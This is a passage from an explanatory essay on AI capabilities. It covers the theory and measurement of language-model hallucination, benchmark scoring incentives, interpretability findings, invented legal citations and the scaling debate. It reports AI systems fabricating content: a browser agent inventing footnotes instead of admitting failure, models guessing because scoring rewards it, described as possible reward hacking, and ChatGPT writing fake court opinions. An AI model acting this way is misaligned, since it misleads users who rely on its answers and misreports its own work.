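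Models have become much better at using computers since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of tasks on an ordinary computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. A current model might well manage the article, but it would still need supervision because it fails more than a quarter of such tasks.

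Long strategy games show a clearer gap between models and people. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra wins 98% of games of Slay the Spire, a card-based video game, at the basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty it wins 17%, and the best model tested wins 20%, whereas top human players win an estimated 85%. This is a gap with experts, since most people would lose far more often than those players. In a harder test of learning, Epoch AI has models play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers, repeatedly. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that there was little evidence that the models improved with experience, whereas most people improve after a few games.

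Physical work is further behind. Mollick leaves it out of his definition of AGI, along with dealing with other people. Robots failed at most real household tasks in Stanford HAI's figures from early 2026, but a robot can drop a plate because of its grip or sensors even if the network controlling it planned the movement correctly.

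## Why language models state falsehoods with confidence

The footnotes that ChatGPT's browser agent made up while moving Epoch AI's article are typical hallucinations. The agent could have reported that it couldn't copy them, but it filled the gap with plausible text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-developed explanation of this behaviour. It argues that pretraining produces false statements for ordinary statistical reasons, and that developers then score models in a way that rewards guessing. *Nature* published a later version in April 2026.

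"Why Language Models Hallucinate" first gives an example about Adam Kalai, one of its authors. In May 2025, he and his colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because he was born in autumn.

### Using a text generator as a judge

Kalai and colleagues compare writing a valid statement with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can be used for the second task, because it gives every possible text a probability. Texts above a chosen threshold count as valid, and the rest count as errors. If a model gives "Paris is the capital of France" a high probability and "Lyon is the capital of France" a very low one, a threshold between the two classifies both correctly.

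They then imagine a test of this judge. Half of the statements come from the same source as the training data, which they assume to be entirely true. The other half are random picks from all the plausible errors. Their theorem is:

*e* ≥ 2*m* − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

- *e* is the model's error rate, the probability that a text it generates is a plausible error.
- *m* is the misclassification rate, the share of test statements that the model misjudges when the threshold is 1/|*E*|.
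- |*V*| is the number of valid texts and |*E*| is the number of plausible errors.
- *δ* compares the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold with the share of real text that does. It is the difference between the two.

This version applies to text written without a prompt. Theorem 1 in the preprint also covers questions, and replaces |*V*|/|*E*| with the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any question.

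The proof is short:

1. Suppose the model misjudges *k* errors as valid. They make up *k*/|*E*| of the errors in the test. Each has a probability above 1/|*E*|, so the model generates one of them with a probability of at least *k*/|*E*|.
2. The valid texts that the model misjudges are the real text below the threshold. By the definition of *δ*, the model puts at least that share of its own output below the threshold, minus *δ*. At most |*V*|/|*E*| of this output can be valid, because there are only |*V*| valid texts and each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. The rest must be errors.
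3. Adding the errors from both steps gives the model's error rate. Valid texts and errors each make up half of the test, so the two misjudged shares add up to 2*m*.

Suppose a model has never seen a person's birthday and assigns each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and every date falls just below it. The model therefore rejects every date, including the right one, which makes up half of the test, so *m* is 0.5. Nothing lies above the threshold, so *δ* is 0. By the theorem, the error rate is at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The actual rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

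### Why calibration matters

Without *δ* the theorem would be false, because a model that always answers "I don't know" never states a falsehood. If the real text in the birthday example always gives the date, all of that model's output lies above the threshold and none of the real text does. *δ* is then 1, and the theorem does not rule out an error rate of zero.

A small *δ* is a weak form of calibration, and pretraining tends to produce it. Suppose 80% of a model's output lies above the threshold but only 70% of real text does. The part of the −ln *p* penalty that depends on this split averages 0.64. Scaling the model's probabilities to match the 70% lowers that part to 0.61, so training pushes the model to make this change.

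The theorem therefore applies mainly to base models, which have had only pretraining. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this, because the base model was well calibrated and became less so after reinforcement learning. Being less calibrated in this sense can be an improvement, since a model that says "I don't know" far more often than people do in its training text imitates that text poorly but may be more truthful.

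### Facts that appear only once

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the share that appear exactly once in the training data predicts how often a base model will be wrong. If someone records 100 birds in a wood and 20 of them belong to species recorded only once, an estimate that Alan Turing devised puts the chance that the next bird will belong to an unrecorded species at about 20%. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, about 20% of further birthday facts from the same source will concern people whose birthdays never appeared in the data.

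A language model can memorise a birthday that appears only once in its training data. The unavoidable errors are about birthdays that never appear there, and the number of birthdays that appear once can be used to estimate how many are missing.

The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version, links this count to the theorem. The training data contain nothing about an unseen birthday, so the date can be treated as if it were drawn at random after training. A model whose judgments were fixed before the draw will be right only half the time on such questions. If these questions make up 20% of the test and the model judges everything else perfectly, it misjudges 10% of the test, so *m* is 0.1 and 2*m* gives an error rate of about 20%.

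The exact bound subtracts corrections from the 20% estimate. With a billion training examples, the corrections total about one percentage point, plus *δ*, so the model should be wrong at least 19% of the time. With a million, they total about 12 points, so the minimum is 8%. Kalai and colleagues also show that some calibrated model can get close to 20%, so the estimate isn't needlessly high.

More training data won't necessarily lower the figure. A larger collection of text repeats some birthdays, but it also mentions many new people once.

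The theory also explains why models seldom misspell words. Spelling follows patterns, so a large network can tell valid spellings from invalid ones, and *m* is close to zero. National capitals don't follow a pattern, since nothing about the word "Australia" indicates that its capital is Canberra. But they appear so often in the training data that hardly any of them are facts seen only once. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, illustrates the difference between tasks with and without a pattern using pet photographs, from which a network can learn to tell cats from dogs but not to work out a pet's birthday.

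Some hallucinations have other causes. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Models receive words as fragments, here D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes counting letters awkward. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly found one D. Better reasoning can remove errors like this, but a model can't work out a stranger's birthday by reasoning. Models also repeat falsehoods from their training data. The theorem doesn't cover these errors because it assumes that the data are true.

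### Why later training does not stop the guessing

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to make them more truthful. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks work against this. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so it scored the same as a wrong answer. Guessing can only help a model's score on such a test. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. DeepSeek's method for training R1 creates the same incentive, because it gives the reward for correctness only when the final answer is right.

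A penalty for errors changes when a model should answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *L* points. A model with a probability *c* of being right can expect *c* − (1 − *c*)*L* points from answering. This is better than the 0 points for "I don't know" only if *c* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*).

Take a guess with a 60% chance of being right. Under plain accuracy scoring, *L* is 0 and the guess is worth 0.6 points on average. If *L* is 3, it is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should decline. With this penalty, it should answer only when it is more than 75% confident. (The preprint lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

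Some school exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, penalise wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want AI benchmarks to do the same and to state in the instructions how confident a model should be before it answers. A single model could then adjust to each threshold and do best under every penalty. Without stated thresholds, a model that guesses often may do best under one penalty and a model that often declines to answer may do best under another. They want the change made to the main benchmarks, because a few separate tests of hallucination won't matter much if developers compete on all the others.

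OpenAI illustrates the problem by comparing two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The table shows the published results from 2025 and a calculation of what each model would have scored per 100 questions under different penalties.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% |
| Score if *L* = 0 | 22 | 24 |
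| Score if *L* = 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Score if *L* = 3 | −56 | −201 |

o4-mini scores higher than the newer model on accuracy alone, although it was wrong almost three times as often. If each wrong answer carries a penalty *L* of more than about 0.04 points, the newer model scores higher. However, the newer model still attempted too many questions for the larger penalties. It was right on only 46% of the questions it attempted, so with *L* = 1 it would have scored better by declining every question.

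These two models differ in more than their readiness to guess, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of scoring. The experiment in the *Nature* paper keeps the models the same and varies their instructions about abstaining, so any reliable change in a model's answers comes from the instructions. *Reproducing the experiments*, the guide to its code, describes asking four leading models all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The experiment tests whether models can abstain when told to, and running it is easier than training a model from the start under a different scoring rule.

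*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) also points out that Kalai and colleagues' theory doesn't empirically separate the two causes of hallucination it names, that a model can't retrieve the fact and that it gains by not abstaining. The November study tries to separate them by comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to retrieve an answer to either kind, but the honest replies to them differ.

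### What happens inside a model

A better scoring rule can help only if a model has some internal sign that it lacks the answer. In 2025 researchers found such a sign in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, by tracing how the model's features affect one another. A feature is a pattern of activity in the network that corresponds to something recognisable, such as basketball or an unfamiliar name.

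When researchers asked a language model which sport Michael Batkin plays, it said that it could find no definite record of him. A group of "can't answer" features, which seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the model something, drove this reply. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features that respond to known names and answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball". The researchers then artificially switched on the "known answer" features for the Batkin question, and the model named a seemingly random sport.

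The default comes from later training. When the researchers gave the same model an unfinished sentence about Batkin's sport instead of a question, it completed the sentence with "Pickleball", as one would expect from pretraining alone.

Hallucinations can occur when a model recognises a name but doesn't know the answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named the AlexNet paper, which he did not write. The features for known names were weakly active and apparently held back the model's default of declining to answer. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined. It also declined, without intervention, when asked about a less well-known researcher.

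This explanation is incomplete. The researchers often had to push features far beyond their normal range, and switching on the features for unknown names did not stop the model from answering about Jordan. But the mechanism may not be limited to Claude, since *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) studies the same choice between answering and declining in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

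The Karpathy error only partly fits the incentive theory. Claude had learned to decline to answer but misjudged when to do it, which could happen even if nothing had rewarded guessing. Training with penalties might still help by teaching a model to distinguish recognizing a name from knowing the answer.

### Whether hallucination can be eliminated

Several papers argue that no amount of training could remove hallucinations entirely. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) uses diagonalisation, a method from mathematical logic. Suppose there are three models and three yes-or-no questions.

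| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | yes | no | no |
| Model B | no | no | yes |
| Model C | yes | yes | yes |
| Truth | no | yes | no |

The last row differs from Model A's answer on the first question, Model B's on the second and Model C's on the third, so every model gets at least one answer wrong. The same construction works for an endless list of models and questions. A slightly stronger version makes every model wrong on infinitely many questions.

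The mathematics is sound, but it has little bearing on hallucination in the ordinary sense. The "truth" in the last row is defined to contradict the models. For any such list of models, there is a possible set of facts under which every model gives some false answer, but those need not be the facts of our world. Xu and colleagues also allow only one correct output for each question and count any other output as a hallucination, including "I don't know". If "I don't know" were always acceptable, a program that printed only that would never hallucinate, and the theorem would be false.

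Later versions of the argument treat abstention in much the same way. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) counts silence or refusal as a failure to complete the task, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) says that refusing to answer "reveals incompleteness". Both descriptions are fair, but a model that leaves a question unanswered hasn't confidently stated a falsehood. These proofs establish that no model can answer every possible question correctly. No other computer program can either, including a neurosymbolic system, so the proofs are no reason to prefer Marcus's remedy.

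*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts a version of the theorem but argues that it matters little in practice. Infinitely many questions can still make up a tiny share of the questions people ask. For example, there are infinitely many questions more than a million words long, but nobody asks them.

Kalai and colleagues reply to the impossibility claims with a counterexample. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer a fixed set of questions, do sums and otherwise say "I don't know", so it would never hallucinate. Vempala (2025), in the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, adds that training after pretraining could in principle reduce the hallucination rate to zero. That seems right, but a program that declines almost everything is of little use, so in practice it matters how many useful answers a model has to give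 up.

In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) say that a model innovates if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. A model that only repeats true training statements can't hallucinate, so hallucination requires innovation. They also prove that models that innovate almost always hallucinate, which is why they call innovation an "almost characterization" of hallucination.

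The proof's two main assumptions are that true statements are rare among all possible statements and that every statement missing from the training data is equally likely to be true. Suppose there are at most 1,000 true statements and a million unseen ones. Each unseen statement then has at most a 0.1% chance of being true, so a model that produces one has at least a 99.9% chance of hallucinating. With 95% probability, at least 98% of the unseen statements it produces will be false.

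The second assumption is reasonable for birthdays but not for anything a model can work out. If neither "4,817 + 2,206 = 7,023" nor "4,817 + 2,206 = 7,024" appears in the training data, the assumption makes them equally likely, although anyone who can add can tell that the first is true. Das and Srivastava also prove a version in which some unseen statements can be more likely than average. But in the example above, that version gives no guarantee once a statement can be 1,000 times as likely as average, as a correct sum can be. AI-written proofs of open problems are also absent from the training data, and Lean can check many of them.

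Das and Srivastava tested the link between novelty and hallucination on very simple models that predict each word from the one to six words before it. They trained the models on 2,350 customer reviews and counted a generated text as a hallucination if it could not pass as a review. The share of generated texts that were new closely tracked the share that were hallucinations. They say it is unclear whether this holds for modern language models, and that feedback on a model's output may reduce hallucination while the model continues to innovate.

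These results suggest that more pretraining alone won't cure hallucination, because some facts will always be missing from the training data. But they don't show that hallucination is a permanent barrier to progress with neural networks. Kalai and colleagues propose remedies that change the scoring but not the basic design of the networks.

### What it costs to reduce hallucination

One remedy is retrieval, where the system searches for documents and gives them to the model before it answers. A model that finds a page with someone's birthday no longer has to guess the date. But the page may be wrong, and reading takes computation. A model that reads five 2,000-token pages before writing a 100-token answer reads 100 times as much as it writes. Kalai and colleagues note that accuracy scoring still rewards guessing when the search fails, and that searching may not help with mistakes such as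 miscounting letters. Das and Srivastava add that a model with retrieval can still make statements that appear in neither its training data nor the documents.

Software can also send a model the same question several times and compare the answers. DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays for Kalai were a clear sign that it was guessing. If a model picks dates at random, three answers will match only about once in 133,000 times. But three answers cost about three times as much as one, and a model can be consistently wrong. If it gives the same wrong date 90% of the time, it will do so three times in a row about 73% of the time.

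Training a model to abstain when it is unsure reduces the number of questions it gets right. Suppose a model faces 100 questions and correctly estimates its chance of being right on each. The chance is 95% for 50 of them, 60% for 30 and 10% for the other 20. The table shows the average results if the model answers only when its confidence is above a given threshold.

| Minimum confidence | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score if *L* = 3 |
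|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 32.5 | 0 | −30 |
| 50% | 65.5 | 14.5 | 20 | 22 |
| 75% | 47.5 | 2.5 | 50 | 40 |

Declining the 20 hardest questions avoids 18 wrong answers and loses only two right ones. Declining the next 30 avoids 12 more wrong answers but loses 18 more right ones. A doctor checking a dose might accept that loss, but someone looking for ideas probably wouldn't.

The model also needs to estimate how likely its answers are to be correct. OpenAI says this can take much less computation than answering correctly. A small model with no ability in Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas a model with some ability has to estimate whether it has enough to answer.

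Abstaining is a crude way to avoid errors in long answers. If a biography makes 20 independent claims and each has a 95% chance of being right, it has a 36% chance of containing no errors. Declining to write it would lose about 19 true claims to avoid about one false one. A good writer would leave out or qualify the doubtful claims, but a benchmark that grades answers only as right, wrong or "I don't know" can't properly reward that.

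## How often models state falsehoods now

The leading models of December 2026 give far fewer wrong answers to short factual questions than those of a year earlier, and web search has made invented sources much less common. Models still attribute claims to real sources that don't support them and present outdated information as current. Larger models usually make fewer errors when they have to answer, but they aren't reliably better at declining to answer when they lack the information. These errors are hard to summarize in one number, partly because researchers use "hallucination rate" for several different quantities.

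### What a hallucination rate measures

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The researchers work for Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. The tested models have no web access and are instructed to answer only if they are confident, because declining is better than being wrong.

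One question asks for the energy content of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. Another model sorts the answers into four classes:

- "24.8" is correct.
- "25" is partially correct, because it lacks the required detail.
- "28.0" is incorrect.
- "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted.

Artificial Analysis then calculates three figures. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so it runs from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate is the share of incorrect answers among all responses that were not correct, which also include partial answers and refusals.

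Claude Fable 5.2 leads the December results in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. Its hallucination rate can be derived from these two figures:

1. The net score is right answers minus wrong ones, so Fable was wrong on 79 − 67 = 12% of all questions.
2. It failed to get 100 − 79 = 21% of the questions right.
3. Its hallucination rate was therefore 12/21, or about 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the exact rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%.

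Fable gave wrong answers to 12% of all the questions, a figure closer to what a user would notice. A second figure measures restraint by counting only the questions Fable didn't get right. It gave wrong answers to 57% of those instead of declining to answer, so on such questions it still guesses more often than it holds back.

Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, has the lowest hallucination rate of any model, 4%, but it gives up a good deal of accuracy to achieve this. Versions of Fable have the top three net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so Carbon's net score is at most 64. At a 4% hallucination rate, that means an accuracy of at most about 65%. By this calculation, Fable gets at least 13 more questions in every 100 right than Carbon does, but it gets 12 wrong, while Carbon gets at most about four wrong.

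Carbon may contain less factual knowledge than Fable, or it may decline some questions it would have got right. If the penalty for a wrong answer were three points instead of one, Fable's score would fall to 79 − 36 = 43, and Carbon would score higher with any accuracy above about 49%.

### How the scores have changed since November 2025

When the benchmark came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A model that declined every question would have come fourth. In April 2026 Claude Opus 4.7 scored 26.17, according to a newsletter by Doroshenko, and by December the best score was 67.

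The table compares Fable with three of the earlier models. Figures marked ≈ are derived from the published ones. "Neither" covers partial answers and refusals.

| Model | Tested | Right | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | Nov 2025 | 39% | ≈49% | ≈12% | 81% | ≈−10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Nov 2025 | 36% | ≈31% | ≈33% | 48% | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Nov 2025 | 16% | ≈22% | ≈62% | 26% | ≈−6 |
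| Claude Fable 5.2 | Dec 2026 | 79% | ≈12% | ≈9% | ≈57% | 67 |

Fable, Anthropic's best model, gave wrong answers to far fewer questions than Claude 4.1 Opus, but its hallucination rate was slightly higher. The improvement, which the hallucination rate alone does not show, came entirely from answering more questions correctly, since the share of partial answers and refusals fell from about 33% to about 9%.

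Among models of the same period, one that answers more questions correctly can also be more likely to guess when it lacks the answer. GPT-5 answered more than twice as many questions correctly as Claude 4.5 Haiku, but it gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it didn't get right, compared with 26% for Haiku. GPT-5 guessed so often that it scored below zero, and Haiku also scored below zero because it got so few answers right.

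The rise from 4.8 to 67 probably understates the progress, because the December scores come from a revised test. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. The rise doesn't seem to come from developers training their models on the published questions, since scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models.

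The questions are deliberately hard, so a 12% error rate on them doesn't mean that Fable is wrong 12% of the time in ordinary use. On well-documented topics, errors were already uncommon in 2025. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites a hallucination rate of around 1% for GPT-5 models writing long answers about such topics without web search. With web search, GPT-5 got 95.1% of SimpleQA's short questions right, which is close to the maximum because an estimated 3% of the benchmark is faulty.

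### Conversations in which models must cite sources

Fan and colleagues built a harder test, HalluHard, because benchmarks like these no longer separated the best models. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, scientific research, medical guidelines and programming. After the model answers, another model takes the user's role and writes a natural follow-up question, then a second one. Each prompt includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

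A program grades the answers on law, research and medicine by taking five claims from each answer, searching for the cited sources and reading their full text. A claim counts as a hallucination if its source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. In programming, the whole answer counts as a hallucination if it uses a software package or function that doesn't exist.

The table gives the percentage of hallucinations for two of the best models in the study, which appeared in February 2026.

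| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 (thinking) | GPT-5.2 (thinking) with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Few people could cite medical guidelines accurately from memory, so the figures for models without search are less alarming than they look. The definition of hallucination here is also broader than usual, because it includes true statements attributed to the wrong article.

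Search helped much more with finding real sources than with reporting them correctly. On the research questions, the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a bad reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, and GPT-5.2's fell from 28.1% to 6.4%. But even with search, the cited source failed to support 29.5% of Opus's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's. Fan and colleagues give the example of a claim that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge. The SimpleQA paper is real and correctly cited, but it says the answers should not change over time.

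Errors like this are harder to catch than an invented title, because a reader has to open the source and find the relevant passage. They are also harder to grade. On a sample of about 120 claims, the program's grades matched human graders' 97.0% of the time on whether the reference was right, but only 87.9% of the time on whether it supported the claim. Some of the failures come from the models' tools, which could not open PDFs from the links the models found, and many research papers are PDFs. Better tools could fix that without changing the model.

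Outside programming, hallucinations became more common as the conversation went on. Between 3% and 20% of the bad references in a first answer appeared again later, which fits the finding by Sinha and colleagues that models make more mistakes when the context contains their earlier ones. In programming, the rate fell, apparently because users' follow-up questions tend to be narrower, such as how to fix one function.

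In a separate test, Fan and colleagues asked models short questions about artworks and research papers, some real but obscure and others made up. Models hallucinated more about the obscure works than about the invented ones, which they often declined to answer questions about. Models may be more likely to guess about a work that appears only rarely in their training data, much as Claude's partial familiarity with Andrej Karpathy led it to name a paper he hadn't written. If so, a model that correctly rejects a made-up title may still be unreliable about a little-known real one.

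The models in the study are about a year old, and Fable 5.2 may well do better. But the gap between finding a source and representing it accurately was too large for a modest improvement to close.

### Whether larger models do better

On HalluHard, larger models in the same family hallucinated less. The average hallucination rate was 85.1% for GPT-5-nano, 75.9% for GPT-5-mini and 71.8% for GPT-5. In the Claude 4.5 family, it was 79.5% for Haiku, the smallest model, 65.6% for Sonnet and 60.0% for Opus. Newer models also hallucinated less than older ones, with GPT-5.2 averaging 58.8%.

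*AA-Omniscience* (2025), the article in which Artificial Analysis launched the benchmark of that name, found that larger models tended to know more but were not always more reliable. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of the models tested, well below the larger Sonnet's 48%. In the December 2026 results, LFM3-1.7B had the third-lowest rate, though its name suggests that it has only 1.7 billion parameters. It presumably achieves this by declining to answer most questions.

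Haiku came out best on AA-Omniscience and worst in its family on HalluHard because the tests reward different things. AA-Omniscience allowed the answer "I don't know", which Haiku often gave. HalluHard called for a detailed answer with sources, so Haiku's lack of knowledge mattered more than its tendency to abstain. Scaling therefore leaves fewer gaps in a model's knowledge, but whether the model abstains when it lacks an answer seems to depend more on how its developer trained it.

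Longer reasoning has similarly mixed effects. On HalluHard's legal questions, GPT-5.2 hallucinated in 46.4% of its claims without reasoning and 25.7% at the highest reasoning setting, but it hallucinated more at the medium setting than at the low one. Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. Models that reasoned for longer also wrote more detailed answers, which gave them more chances to be wrong.

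### Asking the same questions every day

Most benchmarks use each question once, so they don't measure whether a chatbot's answers change from day to day. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact's staff graded the answers by hand for accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions.

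Asking a chatbot the same question repeatedly makes occasional errors much easier to find. If it gets the question wrong one day in 50, a single test has a 2% chance of catching the error, while 70 daily tests have a 76% chance.

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes the results as mixed. The chatbots answered many questions accurately, and none repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive subjects. But they sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed policy changes. Several also gave a single answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between its four nations. For example, prescriptions are free for everyone in Scotland and Wales but not in England, so giving the Scottish rule to someone in England would mislead them.

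When a chatbot gives an outdated rule, or applies a Scottish rule outside Scotland, it has usually retrieved something real and used it at the wrong time or in the wrong place. This differs from inventing a birthday or court case, but it may be just as harmful to a user who relies on the answer. Web search should help if the chatbot finds the latest page and checks its date, but old pages stay online.

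Full Fact's work used only 22 questions, so it is better for finding kinds of error than for estimating how common they are. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026), a larger study of breaking news, reports that the accuracy of six commercial chatbots varied substantially between regions of the world, and that they were much less reliable when a question was flawed.

### Invented citations in court

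The best-known harm from hallucination occurred in a lawsuit against the airline Avianca. In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited at least six court decisions ChatGPT had invented. When the court questioned the cases, the lawyers supplied supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the fake cases.

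The French legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of court decisions about hallucinated material, mostly fake citations. The list had 1,455 decisions by 17 May 2026 and 2,334 by 23 November, the latter according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

The list shows that invented citations regularly reach courts and that the problem isn't confined to careless lawyers. Vaquill, a legal data company, counted 1,492 American entries in October, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. It can't show how often AI invents citations, for several reasons:

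- Nobody knows how many court documents people prepare with AI. Four hundred cases could come from 4,000 documents with an error rate of 10%, or from 400,000 with a rate of 0.1%.
- An entry requires someone to notice the error and a court to discuss it, so undetected errors are missing.
- The list covers some cases in which nobody confirmed that AI was used. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, gives a similar warning about a separate British list, which includes suspected and disputed cases.
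- The AI tool is usually unknown. By Vaquill's count, 466 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers don't identify it, so the list can't tell us much about particular models.

Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* calculates a rate of one documented hallucination per 41,000 American cases filed since the start of 2023. Clio, which sells software to law firms, acknowledges that this leaves out errors nobody caught. The larger problem is that the count of cases includes those in which nobody used AI. AI use is now common in at least some courts. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of the civil suits, excluding debt collection, filed this year in two Californian counties.

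Charlotin's quarterly count has fallen during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then 376. He told Robert that this was largely because of better models and tools. They probably did help, since AI use in legal work has been growing, but some of the decline may disappear as he finds more cases. His list grew by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, but he had logged only 117 cases for the fourth quarter so far. If he sorts cases by decision date, at least 33 of the additions were decided before the fourth quarter.

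The errors also seem to be changing. In February the Fifth Circuit, an American appeals court, said that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law (quoted in Calvert 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). HalluHard found a similar pattern in models with web search, which usually cited real sources but often misreported them. Misreported cases are harder to catch than invented ones, because a clerk has to read the case rather than just look up its name.

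## Whether more of the same is expected to produce AGI

Marcus said that more data and computation would not fix hallucination, among other faults. The leading models now hallucinate less, but they haven't stopped. Both sides in the scaling debate think the years since 2022 have proved them right, partly because they disagree about what counts as the same method.

### The dispute over who was right

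In *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead*, published near the end of 2025, Marcus wrote that the attempt to reach general intelligence simply by scaling language models had failed, as he had said it would. He cited the doubts of prominent researchers at NeurIPS, the field's biggest conference, and surveys in which most companies saw little return on generative AI. The surveys are weak evidence, because a company can fail to profit from a tool for many reasons besides the tool's intelligence.

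Marcus's better argument is about how the systems improved. Marcus (2026) wrote in May that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is a neurosymbolic hybrid because it uses code interpreters (software that runs programs) and a harness written in ordinary code. He had already counted DeepSeek-R1 as partly neurosymbolic because a rule-based program checked some of its answers during training.

The claim about DeepSeek uses the word "neurosymbolic" too broadly. A program that compares an answer with 408 follows a rule, but so does the formula that measured the error in the lemon scores, and nobody would call the lemon network neurosymbolic.

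Claude Code is a better example, because the network leaves exact calculation to the interpreter, much as Marcus recommended. Defenders of scaling can answer that interpreters have existed for decades and could not determine what a user wanted. The advance came from further training networks of the same basic kind, which learned to write, run and fix programs. In 2022 Marcus expected deep learning to be only a tiny part of trustworthy AI, but in these systems it provides most of the abilities that older software lacked.

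Results on ARC-AGI-2 give a rough idea of what neural and symbolic methods each contribute. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes a program with no neural network that searches for short rules explaining each puzzle. It scored 13.33% on the public puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. Combined with the neural system that won in 2025, it scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, so the symbolic search did add something. But Frieder's entry, in which a language model writes the rules as programs, scored 87.22%.

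Marcus was therefore right that developers would need more than bigger pretraining runs and that explicit programs would help, but he was wrong about how much of the work the networks would do.

### Three hypotheses about what AGI requires

The slogan "scaling is enough" can refer to either of the first two hypotheses below, and many critics hold the third.

1. Larger pretraining runs alone will produce AGI.
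2. Scaling all the stages of training, and giving the models tools and memory, will produce AGI.
3. AGI needs a new kind of method, such as explicit symbols inside the model or a network that keeps learning while people use it.

The case that scaling up pretraining will lead to AGI has weakened since 2023. GPT-4 was a large improvement in almost everything, and Marcus accepts that it was a "huge advance" made after his essay. But in November 2024 Sutskever told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. He had an interest in saying so, because his new company had far less money than its rivals. The Obsolete Newsletter also describes reports from unnamed employees that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, improved much less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had on GPT-3, and might not be better at programming at all. The leading developers acted as if pretraining had plateaued and put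 their effort into reasoning models.

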